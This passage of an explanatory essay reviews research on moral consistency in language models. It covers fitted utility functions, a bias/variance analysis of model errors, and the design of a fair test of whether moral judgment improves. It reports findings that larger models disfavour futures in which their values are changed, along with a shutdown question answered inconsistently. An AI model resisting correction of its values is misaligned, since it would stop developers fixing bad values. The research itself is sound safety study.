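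Even if coherent values are no better than incoherent ones, they help with safety because researchers can find out what they are. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a single set of utilities to GPT-4o's choices and found that the model seemed to value some lives more than others. If those utilities described the model's values accurately, developers could try to correct them before the model caused harm.

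But a model with coherent bad values would not undo its own earlier actions, and its users would see fewer of the contradictions that might have alerted them. There is also some evidence that coherent values could be harder to correct. Mazeika and colleagues took pairs of outcomes and described futures in which the model's preference between them had reversed. Coming to prefer a kayak to a large fall in poverty, for example, would be a drastic change. Larger models gave lower utilities than smaller ones did to the futures in which their values had changed most.

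The models were choosing between written descriptions, and Mazeika and colleagues say these choices don't show that current models actively resist having their values changed. Smaller models' noisier utilities could also explain part of the trend, because noise would make their opposition to change look weaker even if it were as strong as that of larger models. Most people who care about poverty would be dismayed to learn that they would one day prefer a kayak to reducing it. Anyone with values, good or bad, will naturally dislike the prospect of having worse ones, but this becomes dangerous when the values are bad and the developer is trying to fix them.

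How much to worry about coherent bad values also depends on how capable models tend to fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's errors can be split into bias, the systematic part, such as always picking the same wrong answer, and variance, the scattered part, such as picking different wrong answers on different occasions. Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family the same questions at least 30 times, on tests of science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety. In every test, errors became more scattered when models reasoned longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but even on a single question, longer attempts were more scattered than shorter ones, with similar accuracy.

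As the Qwen3 models grew, the systematic share of their error rose on easy questions and, less clearly, the scattered share rose on the hardest ones. The scattered share can rise even when a model becomes less erratic. For example, if a small model's error is 50 units of bias and 50 of variance, and a large model's is 10 and 20, the scattered share rises from a half to two thirds even though the variance falls.

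Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In one of their examples, they repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, and it answered differently almost every time, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed aim of staying switched on. Scattered errors are also easier to deal with in principle, since averaging several attempts reduces them. Averaging doesn't reduce systematic errors, and it is often impossible once a system has acted, because many actions can't be undone.

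However, they chose tasks with known right answers, and they believe the models' training objectives for these tasks were close to what people wanted. They expect systematic error to dominate if the training objective is wrong. That is a real possibility for moral judgment, where the people who rate replies may prefer the ones that flatter them. So the result is weak evidence against the worry that models could have coherent bad values.

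### What a fair test would need

The studies used very different measures of quality, and some of those measures overlap with consistency.

| Study | What counted as better | Separate from consistency? |
|---|---|---|
| De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues | Picking the accepted moral of a fable | Yes |
| | Not siding with both storytellers | No |
| | Not accepting the user's framing | Yes, but models did the scoring |
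| Irpan and colleagues | Correct factual answers to plain questions | Yes |
| | Resisting a user's wrong suggestion | Partly |
| Africa and Mani | Less of the fault that training had introduced | Yes |
| Hwang and colleagues | Matching the answer keys for triage and obligations | Yes |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Matching simulated citizens | Yes |
| Hägele and colleagues | Correct answers and working code | Yes |

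None of these researchers asked people whether a model's moral judgments had improved. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did compare their model judges with human ratings of arguments, and the larger Gemma model agreed with each of three experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. But people had written those arguments, and nobody rated the trained model's own.

A fair test would focus on questions on which a model used to reverse itself, since those are where greater consistency has to change its answers. Some of these questions should have an answer that almost everyone accepts, and researchers could count how often the model settled on that answer after training. If it did so in 50 cases out of 100, it would be more consistent but no better at judging. A score of 60 would be borderline evidence of improvement, and 75 would be strong evidence.

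Contested questions have no agreed answers to score against, so people with different moral views would have to compare advice from the old and new versions of the model without knowing which version gave it. They should see only one reply from each version at a time. If they saw a version's replies to both wordings of a question together, they might rate it higher just for being consistent.

The test would also need a second copy of the model, trained for equally long on its own ordinary replies, because Africa and Mani found that such training alone can change behaviour. Each kind of training should be run several times. Some questions should include new facts that ought to change the verdict, so that a model can't do well by ignoring what users tell it. Others should vary something the training did not. For example, if the training only swapped the order of the options, the test should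 include accounts of the same quarrel from each side.
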